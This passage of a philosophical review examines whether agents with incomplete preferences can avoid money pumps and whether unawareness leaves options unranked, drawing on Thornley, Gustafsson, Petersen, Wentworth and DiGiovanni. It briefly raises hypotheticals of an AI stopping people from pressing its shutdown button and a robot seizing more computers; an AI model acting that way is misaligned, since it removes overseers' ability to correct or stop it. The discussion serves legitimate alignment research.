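Gustafsson, who defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that this insensitivity to small changes is what gives the axiom practical content. Simply relabelling a maximiser's ties as unranked pairs would not make it any more exploitable. Gustafsson adds that completeness doesn't require a stored opinion about every pair of options. A calculator doesn't store every sum, and an agent only needs a method that would produce a ranking if it compared the two. (What happens when the agent can't describe one of the options is a matter for "Whether unawareness makes preferences incomplete".)

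### The pump

The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−) and does not rank the album (B) against either. It holds A and knows that it will be offered a swap for B and, if it accepts, a second swap from B to A−.

The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept the first swap. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept the second. It then has the egg minus a dollar, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar by refusing to trade. It has followed a dominated strategy even though it knew in advance which trades it would be offered.

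The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. It fails against an agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album, because that agent would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar and would refuse the second swap.

Still, this pump is weaker than Gustafsson's pump against cyclic pizza preferences, where the agent's preferences required the move that cost it a penny. Here the agent's preferences permit both swaps but don't require either. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may only end up exchanging an album for an egg.

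### Thornley's argument

Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited for step 1 and argued that none of them shows what the step requires. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey don't involve losses. Cox's theorem derives probabilities from axioms about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only beliefs, and an agent with coherent probabilities can still leave a pair of options unranked.

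The complete class theorem comes closest. It is about policies, rules that pick an action for each possible observation. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so deriving completeness from it would be circular.

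Thornley finds the same gap in a 2007 paper by Omohundro that tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern result from the absence of vulnerabilities. A money pump can show that preferences should not be circular, and Omohundro inferred from this that an agent must rank all options. But preferences can avoid circles and still leave some pairs unranked. The gap also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences.

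Thornley is right about the theorems, because each one leaves out losses, constrains only beliefs or assumes the axiom in dispute. The money pump remains, and Thornley answers it with the rule that an agent should never take an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg must then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

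Thornley argues that the rule can never force an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can reason backwards from later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y, because Y is worse than A. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than A. An agent that knew it would have to choose between two options worse than A would have kept A.

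The argument depends on foresight just as much as the money pump does. An agent that didn't foresee its later options might end up preferring something it turned down to everything it has left. "Choosing in decision trees that grow unexpectedly" covers that case.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a comment on Thornley's essay, Yudkowsky proposed the missing theorem. Whenever the agent faces two options it hasn't ranked, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the agent has no preference that would make it object. Yudkowsky argued that this, combined with the complete class theorem, makes at least one coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object as soon as a swap led to something worse than an option it had given up.

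Yudkowsky then changed the challenge, asking for an example of something that steers the future powerfully, can't be described as a maximiser and isn't dominated, with its actual choices spelled out. He argued that a rock can't be dominated because it has no preferences, but no one would take a rock as a refutation of coherence theorems. Thornley thought the rock a poor comparison, because an observer can describe it as indifferent between all options, and those preferences are complete.

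The example of the egg and the album meets part of the challenge. The agent always chooses the egg over the egg minus a dollar. When it chooses between the album and either version of the egg, it sometimes takes the album and sometimes the egg. No fixed scores for the three items could produce this pattern, because the album would have to tie with both versions of the egg, which don't tie with each other. Once the agent has refused the egg, it never takes the egg minus a dollar, and it never follows a dominated strategy.

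An agent could be extremely effective at getting what it ranks highly and still leave many pairs of options unranked, but the example doesn't show whether powerful systems will be like this. Thornley granted in the same discussion that people who build the most powerful agent they can, with a poor understanding of it, may well get something close to a maximiser. But Thornley rejects the claim that money pumps would turn a powerful agent into a maximiser if it did not start out as one.

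### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Thornley's rule requires the agent to consider the past. By the second offer the egg is gone, and Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost. On this view, only the options the agent can still reach affect what it is rational to choose, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.

If that is right, taking the egg minus a dollar at the second offer can't be irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer anything else it can still get. So the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent doesn't give something up for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of the same thing, unless the later choice also includes something it prefers. An agent that takes this precaution keeps the egg and avoids Chang's pump.

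But the precaution makes the agent vulnerable to another pump. The agent again holds the egg and gets up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

Suppose the agent can't rank the egg against the album, even if one of them costs it a dollar or two. At the fourth offer, it might either keep the egg or take the album minus a dollar. If it accepts the third offer, it gets the album. Refusing could leave it with the album minus a dollar, which is worse, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. At the second offer, it might therefore end up with either the egg minus two dollars or the album. If it accepts the first offer, it gets the egg minus one dollar. Refusing could leave it with the egg minus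 two dollars, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus one dollar. So it pays a dollar at the start, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

This pump is forcing, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids it. At the fourth offer, the agent has already turned down the album, so it won't take the album minus a dollar. At the second, it has already turned down the egg minus one dollar, so it won't take the egg minus two dollars. If it refuses the first offer, it can therefore end up only with the egg or the album, without paying anything, so it refuses.

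The disagreement is therefore about separability. Gustafsson rejects plans that bind an agent's later choices in general, and the case against them is strong when preferences are cyclic. A pizza eater who tries to escape the earlier pump by refusing all three offers must turn down pineapple at the end, despite preferring it to the mushroom slice they already have. An agent with unranked pairs never has to turn down an option it prefers. Thornley's rule only selects among options that the agent's preferences already allow, as a tie-breaker would. Gustafsson considers this reply and answers that being certain it will pick the album wouldn't make it irrational for the agent to pick the egg minus a dollar, unless separability is false.

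Gustafsson lists other assumptions. One is that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. Another is that if a small loss to one of two unranked options leaves them unranked, some small loss to the other must also leave them unranked. A third is that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, however unlikely.

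The last assumption is appropriate in a theory of rationality but doesn't help much in predicting what AI systems will be like. Developers have reason to remove a weakness from an AI system only if the weakness is likely enough to cause a loss. Separability has a similar limitation. Even if it is irrational to care about sunk costs, a machine can easily keep a record of the offers it has refused, and a machine that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing in Gustafsson's pump. The pump may show that incomplete preferences are irrational, but it gives little reason to expect advanced AI to lack them.

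### Why not subagents?

John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. He retracted this claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, and credited Nate Soares with the counterargument. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it decides in advance how to rank the pairs of options it has left unranked.

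Their example treats such an agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share one pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. John's and David's utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. It leaves anchovy unranked against both, because John and David disagree about it.

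A simplified version of the set-up shows how John and David can both gain by giving up their vetoes. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, which John vetoes. In the other, they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, which David vetoes. They end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If, before learning which case they are in, both promise not to use their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. The chance of anchovy is the same, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so John's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

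If the second case is three times as likely as the first, the same promise lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David promise to allow the swap with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays at 3/4, and a 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, so both gain again.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. A single agent could make the promise to itself by changing its own preferences. They argue that the incentive disappears only when no such trio remains, and that preferences without one fit a utility function. Incomplete preferences would therefore be unstable, and a capable agent would tend to complete them.

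Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive argument that others should make rigorous, and they point out several weak spots. The argument requires John and David to agree about how likely each offer is. It also requires them to be oddly short-sighted, because they plan ahead when they make the promise but consider only the current swap when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this combination is realistic when a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

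Thornley replied in the discussion of that essay that the veto is at fault, not the unranked pairs. In a version of the egg pump where the second swap leads to the egg plus a dollar, an agent that vetoes the first swap keeps the plain egg and misses the dollar. Thornley's original rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to options the agent has already turned down. So Thornley proposed a second rule, the Caprice Rule, which also accounts for future trades. It assumes that a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, as John's and David's do for the committee. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. It then chooses freely among the rest.

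In the two-case pizza example, with equally likely cases, the committee has four plans.

| Plan | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.5 | 2 |
| Allow both swaps | 2 | 2.5 |
| Allow only mushroom to anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Allow only anchovy to pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Allowing both swaps scores higher than refusing both on both utility functions, so the Caprice Rule excludes refusing both. None of the other three plans scores higher than another on both functions, so the committee may follow any of them. The committee therefore avoids the dominated plan without making a promise or ranking anchovy against the other toppings.

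Thornley also argued that an agent that can foresee the trades can use the Caprice Rule. If it can't foresee them, then missing a better pizza is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, and the agent won't notice anything that would lead it to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents are usually between these two cases. They plan ahead without knowing which trades will come up, and small decision trees are a poor model of their situation. Thornley responded by adding chance events to the tree and applying the rule to the resulting lotteries. That works for offers the agent can assign a probability to, which is all that a test without unawareness requires.

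Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more convincing as a claim about how training might shape a short-sighted AI than about what a far-sighted AI would do to itself. If training penalises every missed gain, it may push the AI's preferences towards completeness, but the effect depends on which offers are common. Suppose a short-sighted agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise, and that whichever it picks, it misses an improved version of that option half the time. The chance of a missed gain is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for any p, so making the agent always pick A or always pick B wouldn't reduce it.

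### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen set out to prove that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in decision trees of any finite size. The proof uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which the agent applies at each choice.

1. List the plans that are still available. A plan specifies what to do at every later choice, for each way that chance events might turn out.
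2. Remove every plan that the agent ranks below another on the list.
3. Remove any remaining plan if the agent is indifferent between it and one already removed, and repeat until there are no more to remove.
4. Among the plans that remain, set aside those that were dominated at an earlier point, when more plans were available. Choose freely among the rest.

Steps 2 and 3 come from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. Bradley requires only that they contain no cycle with a strict preference. This rules out preferring A to B while being indifferent between B and C and between C and A. But an agent that prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C may leave A and C unranked. Step 2 then removes B and step 3 removes C, so the agent takes A.

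In Chang's pump, the agent starts with three plans: keep the egg, swap it for the album, or make both swaps. Step 2 removes the third plan, which ends with the egg minus a dollar. If the agent swaps the egg for the album, it then faces the second offer, where steps 2 and 3 leave both the album and the egg minus a dollar because they are unranked. Step 4 removes the egg minus a dollar because keeping the egg dominated it at the start. In the version where the second swap leads to the egg plus a dollar, step 2 removes the plan of keeping the plain egg, so the agent doesn't miss the gain. Step 4 only chooses between plans that the agent's current preferences allow, so it never makes the agent choose against them.

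Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if no money pump, forcing or non-forcing, works on it. This rules out even cases in which the agent might, but need not, miss a sure gain. The theorems cover different ways of planning.

- An agent may pick an acceptable plan at each point and start on it, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. With Petersen's rule, this agent is invulnerable if it faces no uncertainty. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
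- An agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards is invulnerable even without that restriction. Bradley's two steps alone don't guarantee this, so step 4 is necessary here.
- An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is invulnerable by construction.

These results hold for any number of trades, so they answer Wentworth's complaint about small decision trees. They assume that the tree is finite and correctly represents the agent's situation. Under those assumptions, step 1 is false as a general claim, because an agent can avoid every dominated strategy without being representable as an expected utility maximiser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on this work to argue that rational agency doesn't require expected utility theory. It suggests designing tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally consistent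 but don't fit any single utility function.

### What the rules cost

Under Thornley's and Petersen's rules, predicting an agent's choices requires knowing its history as well as its preferences. An agent that gave up the egg must refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, but an agent with the same preferences that had the album all along may accept.

One objection, raised in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, is that each arbitrary choice restricts later ones, so the agent gradually comes to act as though its preferences were complete. Thornley accepted that this could happen once the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen.

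Petersen replies that an agent's actual choice doesn't show that its preferences required it. Imagine a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still doesn't prefer hay to water. Petersen argues that when the agent knows the decision tree, following the rule doesn't reduce the set of plans that were acceptable at the start. (When the tree can grow, some unranked pairs may get settled in practice, and Petersen proves limits on how many.)

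Wentworth was not persuaded, and argued that Petersen's rule only moves the completion of preferences to the beginning. The agent picks one plan and from then on acts like an agent with complete preferences that match it. This matters because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Wentworth's worry is that a system with no preference about its shutdown button might pick a plan in which nobody presses it, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that the rule alone wouldn't prevent this and that Thornley's proposal needs its further conditions. ("How consistent present AI systems are" describes attempts to train AI in this way.)

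Wentworth and Petersen are answering different questions. An observer who watches the agent only once can always fit a utility function to the result by scoring that result highest. The observer can detect the unranked pair only by watching the agent face the same choice several times, or by knowing what it would have done in other circumstances. Petersen is therefore right that the agent's preferences remain incomplete. But people who have to live with one powerful system may care more about what it does after choosing its plan, and they can learn little about that from knowing that it can't be money-pumped.

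Gambles raise a further difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar, so it seems clearly better. But however the coin landed, the left box holds one item plus a dollar and the right box holds the other item, and the agent doesn't rank those. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must prefer the left box. The Caprice Rule gives the same result, because the left box has higher expected utility on every utility function.

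Averaging in this way can violate a principle called Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and must choose between a gamble and a sure outcome. The gamble has an even chance of an outcome that scores 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, and of one that scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. The sure outcome scores 4 on both. The gamble averages 5 on each function, so the Caprice Rule requires the agent to take it, even though the agent doesn't prefer either of the gamble's possible outcomes to the sure one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom.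 The paper proposes keeping Negative Dominance and looking for a decision theory without independence.

This is a reason to find the Caprice Rule odd, but it doesn't bring back the money pump, since the agent that takes the gamble has not passed up anything it prefers.

### What the agent has to know

The rules differ in how much of the decision tree an agent must know, both to follow them and to get the protection they are meant to provide.

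| Rule | To follow the rule | To get its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's original rule | Past offers only | The whole decision tree, to be sure that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences |
| Caprice Rule | The whole decision tree | The whole decision tree |
| Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality | The whole decision tree, including plans that are no longer available | The whole decision tree |
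| Wentworth and Lorell's advance promise | How likely each kind of offer is | How likely each kind of offer is |

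## Whether unawareness makes preferences incomplete

The egg and the album are unranked because the person values them in ways that are hard to compare. Unawareness could leave options unranked even when an agent knows exactly what it cares about. If the agent is unaware of some of the outcomes each option could lead to, it might be unable to tell which option would bring more of what it values. If agents in a large world are usually in this position, incomplete preferences would be common among advanced AI systems without anyone having to design them in.

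### DiGiovanni's argument

The AI safety researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that unawareness leaves options unranked. His argument is about people, specifically impartial altruists, who want to improve the total welfare of all sentient beings, however distant in space and time. It has three premises.

1. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to take every possible consequence into account, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems like the kind of thing that does good.
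2. If a person understands the consequences only coarsely enough, they have no such reason. Any exact figure for the value of A or B would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which is higher.
3. People do understand the total consequences of their actions that coarsely.

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer one available action to another. People can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

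The second premise relies on imprecise credences, which represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function is one defensible way of filling in what the agent doesn't know. DiGiovanni counts option A as better than option B only if A has the higher expected value on every function in the set. If A has the higher expected value on some functions and B on others, the two are unranked. The corresponding choice rule, maximality, permits an option unless another is better on every function. When the only two options available are unranked, maximality permits both.

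DiGiovanni's example for the third premise is work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing disaster even if their goals are bad. Suppose this work lowers the chance that AIs take over and colonise space by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance that benevolent humans colonise space by 1 point and the chance that malevolent humans do so by 0.1 points, and the remaining 0.9 points go to all other outcomes. On DiGiovanni's scale, the AI future is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the other outcomes 0. The benevolent future could be worth anything from 0.2 to 2. If it is worth 2, the expected value of the work is

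−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0058.

If it is worth 0.2, the result is −0.0122, so the work does more harm than good. DiGiovanni sees no way to choose between these figures that isn't arbitrary.

Someone making this calculation has considered the possibility that benevolent humans colonise space, but that possibility covers futures that differ enormously in value, and nobody can list them all. Unawareness is therefore a problem even without a catch-all, whenever the listed possibilities are too coarse to be given a value.

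### A worked example

Suppose an agent compares two options, X and Y. X is better by 4 on everything the agent has foreseen. The agent also knows that it may have missed something, so it adds a catch-all. Its evidence is compatible with any probability c for the catch-all from 0.05 to 0.2. If something unforeseen does happen, the average difference in value between the options (X minus Y), written d, could be anything from −50 to +50. The expected advantage of X is

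4 × (1 − c) + c × d.

| Probability of the catch-all (c) | Difference within the catch-all (d) | Expected advantage of X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +50 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | −50 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | +50 | 13.2 |
| 0.2 | −50 | −6.8 |

When d is −50, X's advantage over Y is 4 − 54c, which is positive only if c is below 4/54, or about 7.4 per cent. If c always stayed below that figure, X would be better on every admissible assignment. But c can be as high as 20 per cent, so Y is better on some assignments and the two options are unranked.

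The options are also unranked rather than tied. If X improves by 1 whatever happens, which would break a tie, its expected advantage runs from −5.8 to 14.2, and the options are still unranked. An improvement of more than 6.8 would make X better on every assignment. The gap in the agent's preferences is therefore limited in size, and an exploiter or a designer could close it by offering a large enough improvement.

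Unawareness leaves two options unranked only when what the agent has missed might affect them differently. Uncertainty about the value of each option is not enough. Suppose something unforeseen would reduce the values of X and Y by the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 50. The agent would then know little about how well either option will turn out, but d would be 0 and X would be ahead by at least 3.2.

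### Can the agent fill the gap?

An agent that has no idea whether unforeseen possibilities favour X or Y might assume that they cancel out, which sets d to 0 and makes X better. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which option they favour is no reason to think they favour neither. Even if the agent starts out assuming that they cancel out, it can't easily maintain that assumption. When it discovers a new drawback of X, it also learns something about the kind of consideration it has been missing, so it should probably change its view of the rest, but nothing determines by how much. Its discoveries also aren't a fair sample, since what people think of depends on their interests, their reading and the people around them. An AI system's discoveries would similarly depend on its training data and on where it searches first.

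The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that unawareness is fundamentally harder to deal with than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases an agent has to make trade-offs without full information. DiGiovanni answers that an uncertain agent can at least say what it is trading off. A roulette player who doesn't know where the ball will land can still list the numbers on the wheel and the payout for each, but an unaware agent can't list all the possible outcomes. The same difficulty arose with scoring a catch-all, and DiGiovanni is right that giving the catch-all a number doesn't justify that number.

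But the choice of range needs justification too. If the range for c stopped at 0.07 instead of 0.2, the agent would prefer X, and the evidence may not favour one endpoint over the other. DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are partly arbitrary, but argues that any formal summary of vague evidence will have somewhat arbitrary edges, and that a single number adds further precision the evidence doesn't support. This is a fair defence of imprecise credences in general. It gives less support to the claim that two particular options are unranked, because that can depend on exactly where a range ends.

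Another reply treats unawareness as unfinished thinking. People often change their minds on hearing an argument that uses only facts they already knew, so they lacked a calculation. Chess programs always lack some calculations, because every consequence of a move follows from the rules but working them all out would take far too long. Stockfish searches in rounds and considers how often its preferred move has changed when deciding how long to search. In one search, the preferred move changed in round 16 and back in round 18. Stockfish kept searching until the move had stayed the same for three rounds, and then played it.

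An agent could similarly use its past changes of mind to estimate how far its verdict still has to move. Let v be its current estimate of X's advantage, and let R be the average squared size of the change that unlimited further thought would make to that estimate. If the agent can't predict the direction of its own revisions, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality implies that

probability of a reversed verdict ≤ R / (R + v²).

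With v = 4 and R = 1, the chance that further thought would reverse the verdict is at most 1/17, or about 6 per cent. With R = 100, the bound is 86 per cent, which is too high to be useful. On this view, unawareness is an error term that the agent can reduce by thinking further, until it is small enough to ignore.

This works well for problems like chess, where the rules determine everything the program might have missed. It also requires important considerations to come up early, since otherwise a long run without surprises is weak evidence that nothing important was missed. Outside such problems, the formula still needs a definite value for R and assumes that upward and downward revisions balance on average, and DiGiovanni disputes that kind of assumption about the unforeseen. Thinking for longer also can't supply facts that the agent has never observed. A system that acts in the world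 may encounter the equivalent of a new kind of chess piece in the middle of a game, which never happens to Stockfish.

### Agents with narrower goals

Critics also say that DiGiovanni's argument proves too much. Somebody about to eat a sandwich can't list everything that might follow, yet it would be absurd to say they have no reason to eat it. DiGiovanni replies that people understand the relevant mechanisms and have eaten many sandwiches without disaster, so the range of admissible values is narrow and eating the sandwich is better across all of it. The critics answer that an unknown mechanism is, by definition, one that nobody understands, and that past experience is evidence about the next sandwich only if that sandwich is relevantly similar.

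The critics are right that nothing guarantees the range is narrow, but DiGiovanni's reply requires only that people have better evidence about sandwiches than about the whole future, which they do. The third premise is therefore a claim about one very demanding goal, improving the welfare of the cosmos. Most AI systems have tasks that are more like eating a sandwich.

A narrower goal shrinks the range for d, because most surprises don't affect what the agent cares about. If a surprise could make a difference of at most 10 in either direction, X's advantage in the worked example is at least 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the agent prefers X. The same holds for any limit below 16.

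A shorter horizon mainly shrinks the range for c. If the possible difference stays at 50 in either direction and the chance of something unforeseen is at most 1 per cent a month, then c is at most 6.8 per cent over seven months. That is below the threshold of 7.4 per cent, so X is better on every assignment. Over eight months c can reach 7.7 per cent, and the options are unranked again.

But a goal with a narrow subject can still have a very long horizon. To decide whether to seize more computers, Omohundro's chess robot would have to consider how people and rival systems might respond over decades. Their responses could destroy the robot or leave it much more powerful, so the robot may be in much the same position as the altruist when it makes this decision, though not when it chooses chess moves.

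Even when an agent can't rank X and Y, it may be able to rank plans that involve them. Suppose the agent will read a report that is equally likely to raise or lower the expected advantage of X over Y by 1. One plan is to choose X after good news and Y after bad news. Another is to ignore the report and toss a coin to decide between them. If X's current advantage on some assignment is D, the first plan is worth (D + 1)/2 more than always choosing Y, and the second is worth D/2 more. The first plan is therefore better by 1/2 on every assignment, even though the agent still won't be able to rank X and Y after reading the report.

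So an agent with unranked options need not be passive or indifferent to evidence. DiGiovanni replies to such arguments that gathering information has side effects of its own, which may leave research and no research unranked for an impartial altruist. Side effects are much less of a concern for an AI system with a narrow task and an easy way to look something up. But the example requires definite odds of good and bad news.

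### Giving the unknown a utility

Some economists model agents that know they are unaware of something and still rank every option. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) gives the example of a patient choosing between two medicines, one that doctors have used for years and a new one that has done better in tests. Each medicine can succeed, fail, or have a third outcome, "none of the above", which covers side effects that nobody has imagined. The model has nine states, one for each pair of outcomes. The patient assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, including "none of the above".

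For example, let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 70 per cent of the time and never does anything unexpected, so it is worth 0.7. The new one succeeds 75 per cent of the time, fails 15 per cent of the time and does something unforeseen in the other 10 per cent. If the unknown has utility u, the new medicine is worth 0.75 + 0.1u. The patient takes the new medicine if u is above −0.5 and the old one if it is below. Karni and Vierø interpret u as an attitude towards the unknown, higher for people who find it exciting and lower for those who fear it.

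The patient's choices can reveal this attitude. Someone can promise to deliver whatever new outcome turns up, if one does, and the model derives u from the agent's preferences over such promises. The promise has to be conditional because there may be no unknown outcome to deliver. Choices can also show that the agent suspects it is missing something. For example, a patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still take the old one, which makes sense if the patient is worried about an outcome that is neither success nor failure. Karni and Vierø suggest using the same method for outcomes that a person knows about but may have forgotten to consider, so it would also cover an AI system that fails to use something in its memory.

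An agent like this is aware of its unawareness and has complete preferences, but they are complete because the model's first axiom rules out unranked options. Under that axiom, if an agent doesn't prefer A to B, and doesn't prefer B to C, then it doesn't prefer A to C. The person with the egg and the album violates this. They don't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, or the album to the plain egg, but they do prefer the egg plus a dollar to the plain egg. Karni and Vierø show how an agent with complete preferences can take the unknown into account, but they don't try to show that an agent facing the unknown must have complete preferences.

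Their model also gives every unknown outcome the same utility. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) instead lets the utility of the unknown vary with both the action and the state, since people may expect good surprises from one action and bad ones from another. For instance, someone might expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare.

In one of Vierø's examples, a person can choose between two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions, or have neither. They associate the first with some unknown benefit and the second with some unknown harm, so they prefer the first vaccine to no vaccine and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both simply as "vaccine" will conclude that the person prefers a vaccine to no vaccine and no vaccine to a vaccine. This apparent cycle comes from the observer's description of the options, so no one could exploit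 it with a money pump. If the person pays to swap the second vaccine for none, and then pays again to get the first, they end up with what they wanted most.

Completeness is again an axiom in this model. The extra freedom makes the model harder to test, because an observer can explain nearly any ranking of actions that might have unforeseen results by adjusting the utility of the unknown for each action. Vierø proposes a test for whether an agent distinguishes between unknowns, but shows that it can't determine how many kinds the agent distinguishes.

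### Imprecise credences with complete preferences

Unawareness also makes beliefs imprecise in other models, as DiGiovanni says it does, but some of these models keep preferences complete. In *Ambiguity and Awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020) derive a set of probability functions from what an agent is unaware of. In their example, a policy-maker facing an epidemic can order a quarantine or run a cheap hygiene campaign. A successful campaign is worth 1, a successful quarantine is worth 1/2 because of its cost, and an uncontrolled epidemic is worth 0. The quarantine works with probability 4/5, so its expected value is 0.4.

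Whether the campaign works depends partly on household size, which the policy-maker has never thought of. The chance of success is 7/11 (64 per cent) if households are small and 9/26 (35 per cent) if they are large. Trials in other countries have produced both results, and the policy-maker doesn't know why they differ. Grant and colleagues represent the policy-maker's beliefs by the set of probabilities from 9/26 to 7/11. The table compares two ways of choosing under those beliefs with the choice of a policy-maker who knows about household size and gives small households a probability of 11/24.

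| Policy-maker | Value of the campaign | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of household size | 0.48 | Campaign |
| Unaware, judges by the worst case | 0.35 | Quarantine |
| Unaware, follows maximality | 0.35 to 0.64 | Either |

The two unaware policy-makers have the same beliefs, but only the one who follows maximality leaves the options unranked. Someone who scores each option by its worst case can compare any two. DiGiovanni's argument therefore requires both imprecise credences and a reason to rank one option above another only when it is better under every probability function in the set. DiGiovanni argues that any other way of combining the functions brings back the arbitrary precision that the set was meant to avoid. The worst-case rule needs no further weights, but it is pessimistic, and ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, as Wyeth and Hutter noted of AIXI.

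The model of Grant and colleagues contains both kinds of preference. An agent unambiguously prefers one option to another if the first is better on every function in the set, and this relation is incomplete. The agent also has an overall preference, which the first axiom requires to be complete. Grant and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that it applies only to options the agent can describe, so it doesn't demand too much of a limited mind. This addresses the worry about how many options there are to rank, but not the worry about two options that the agent can describe without being able to describe their consequences.

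Each probability function in the model's set represents what a fully aware version of the agent would believe if it learned how the missing facts had turned out. The set shrinks as the agent becomes aware of more, and full awareness leaves a single function. The model shows how unawareness could produce a well-behaved set of probabilities. But an agent in a large world can't check its beliefs against those of its fully aware self, so it can't use the model to find out what its own set should be.

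### Would an AI tolerate arbitrary numbers?

All three models assume completeness, so none of them supports the claim that advanced AI will have complete preferences. They do show that an agent can have complete preferences despite being unaware of some possibilities. It can give the catch-all a number and rank everything it can describe, even if it has no good reason to choose that number over another.

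DiGiovanni's first premise is about what a person needs to justify a preference, but an AI system may have preferences it can't justify. A program that gives each option a single score will rank all the options it scores, however weak the grounds for those scores. So the argument from unawareness doesn't imply that every machine will have incomplete preferences. It applies most directly to a system that developers have built or trained to leave options unranked when it lacks enough reason to rank them.

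An agent can avoid losses whether it gives the unknown an arbitrary value or leaves the options unranked, so the need to avoid losses doesn't settle which kind of system to expect. Suppose the patient in the medicine example values the unknown at −0.2 on Monday and at −1 on Tuesday. The new medicine is then worth 0.73 on Monday and 0.65 on Tuesday, while the old one is worth 0.7 on both days. The patient would pay 0.02 on Monday to swap the old medicine for the new one and another 0.02 on Tuesday to swap back, losing 0.04 in total. An agent that picks an arbitrary value can avoid this loss by keeping that value fixed. An agent that leaves the options unranked can avoid a similar loss by keeping track of the plans it has given up, as Petersen's rule requires. Avoiding these losses therefore takes some consistency over time, but it doesn't require complete preferences.

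## Beliefs that change when awareness grows

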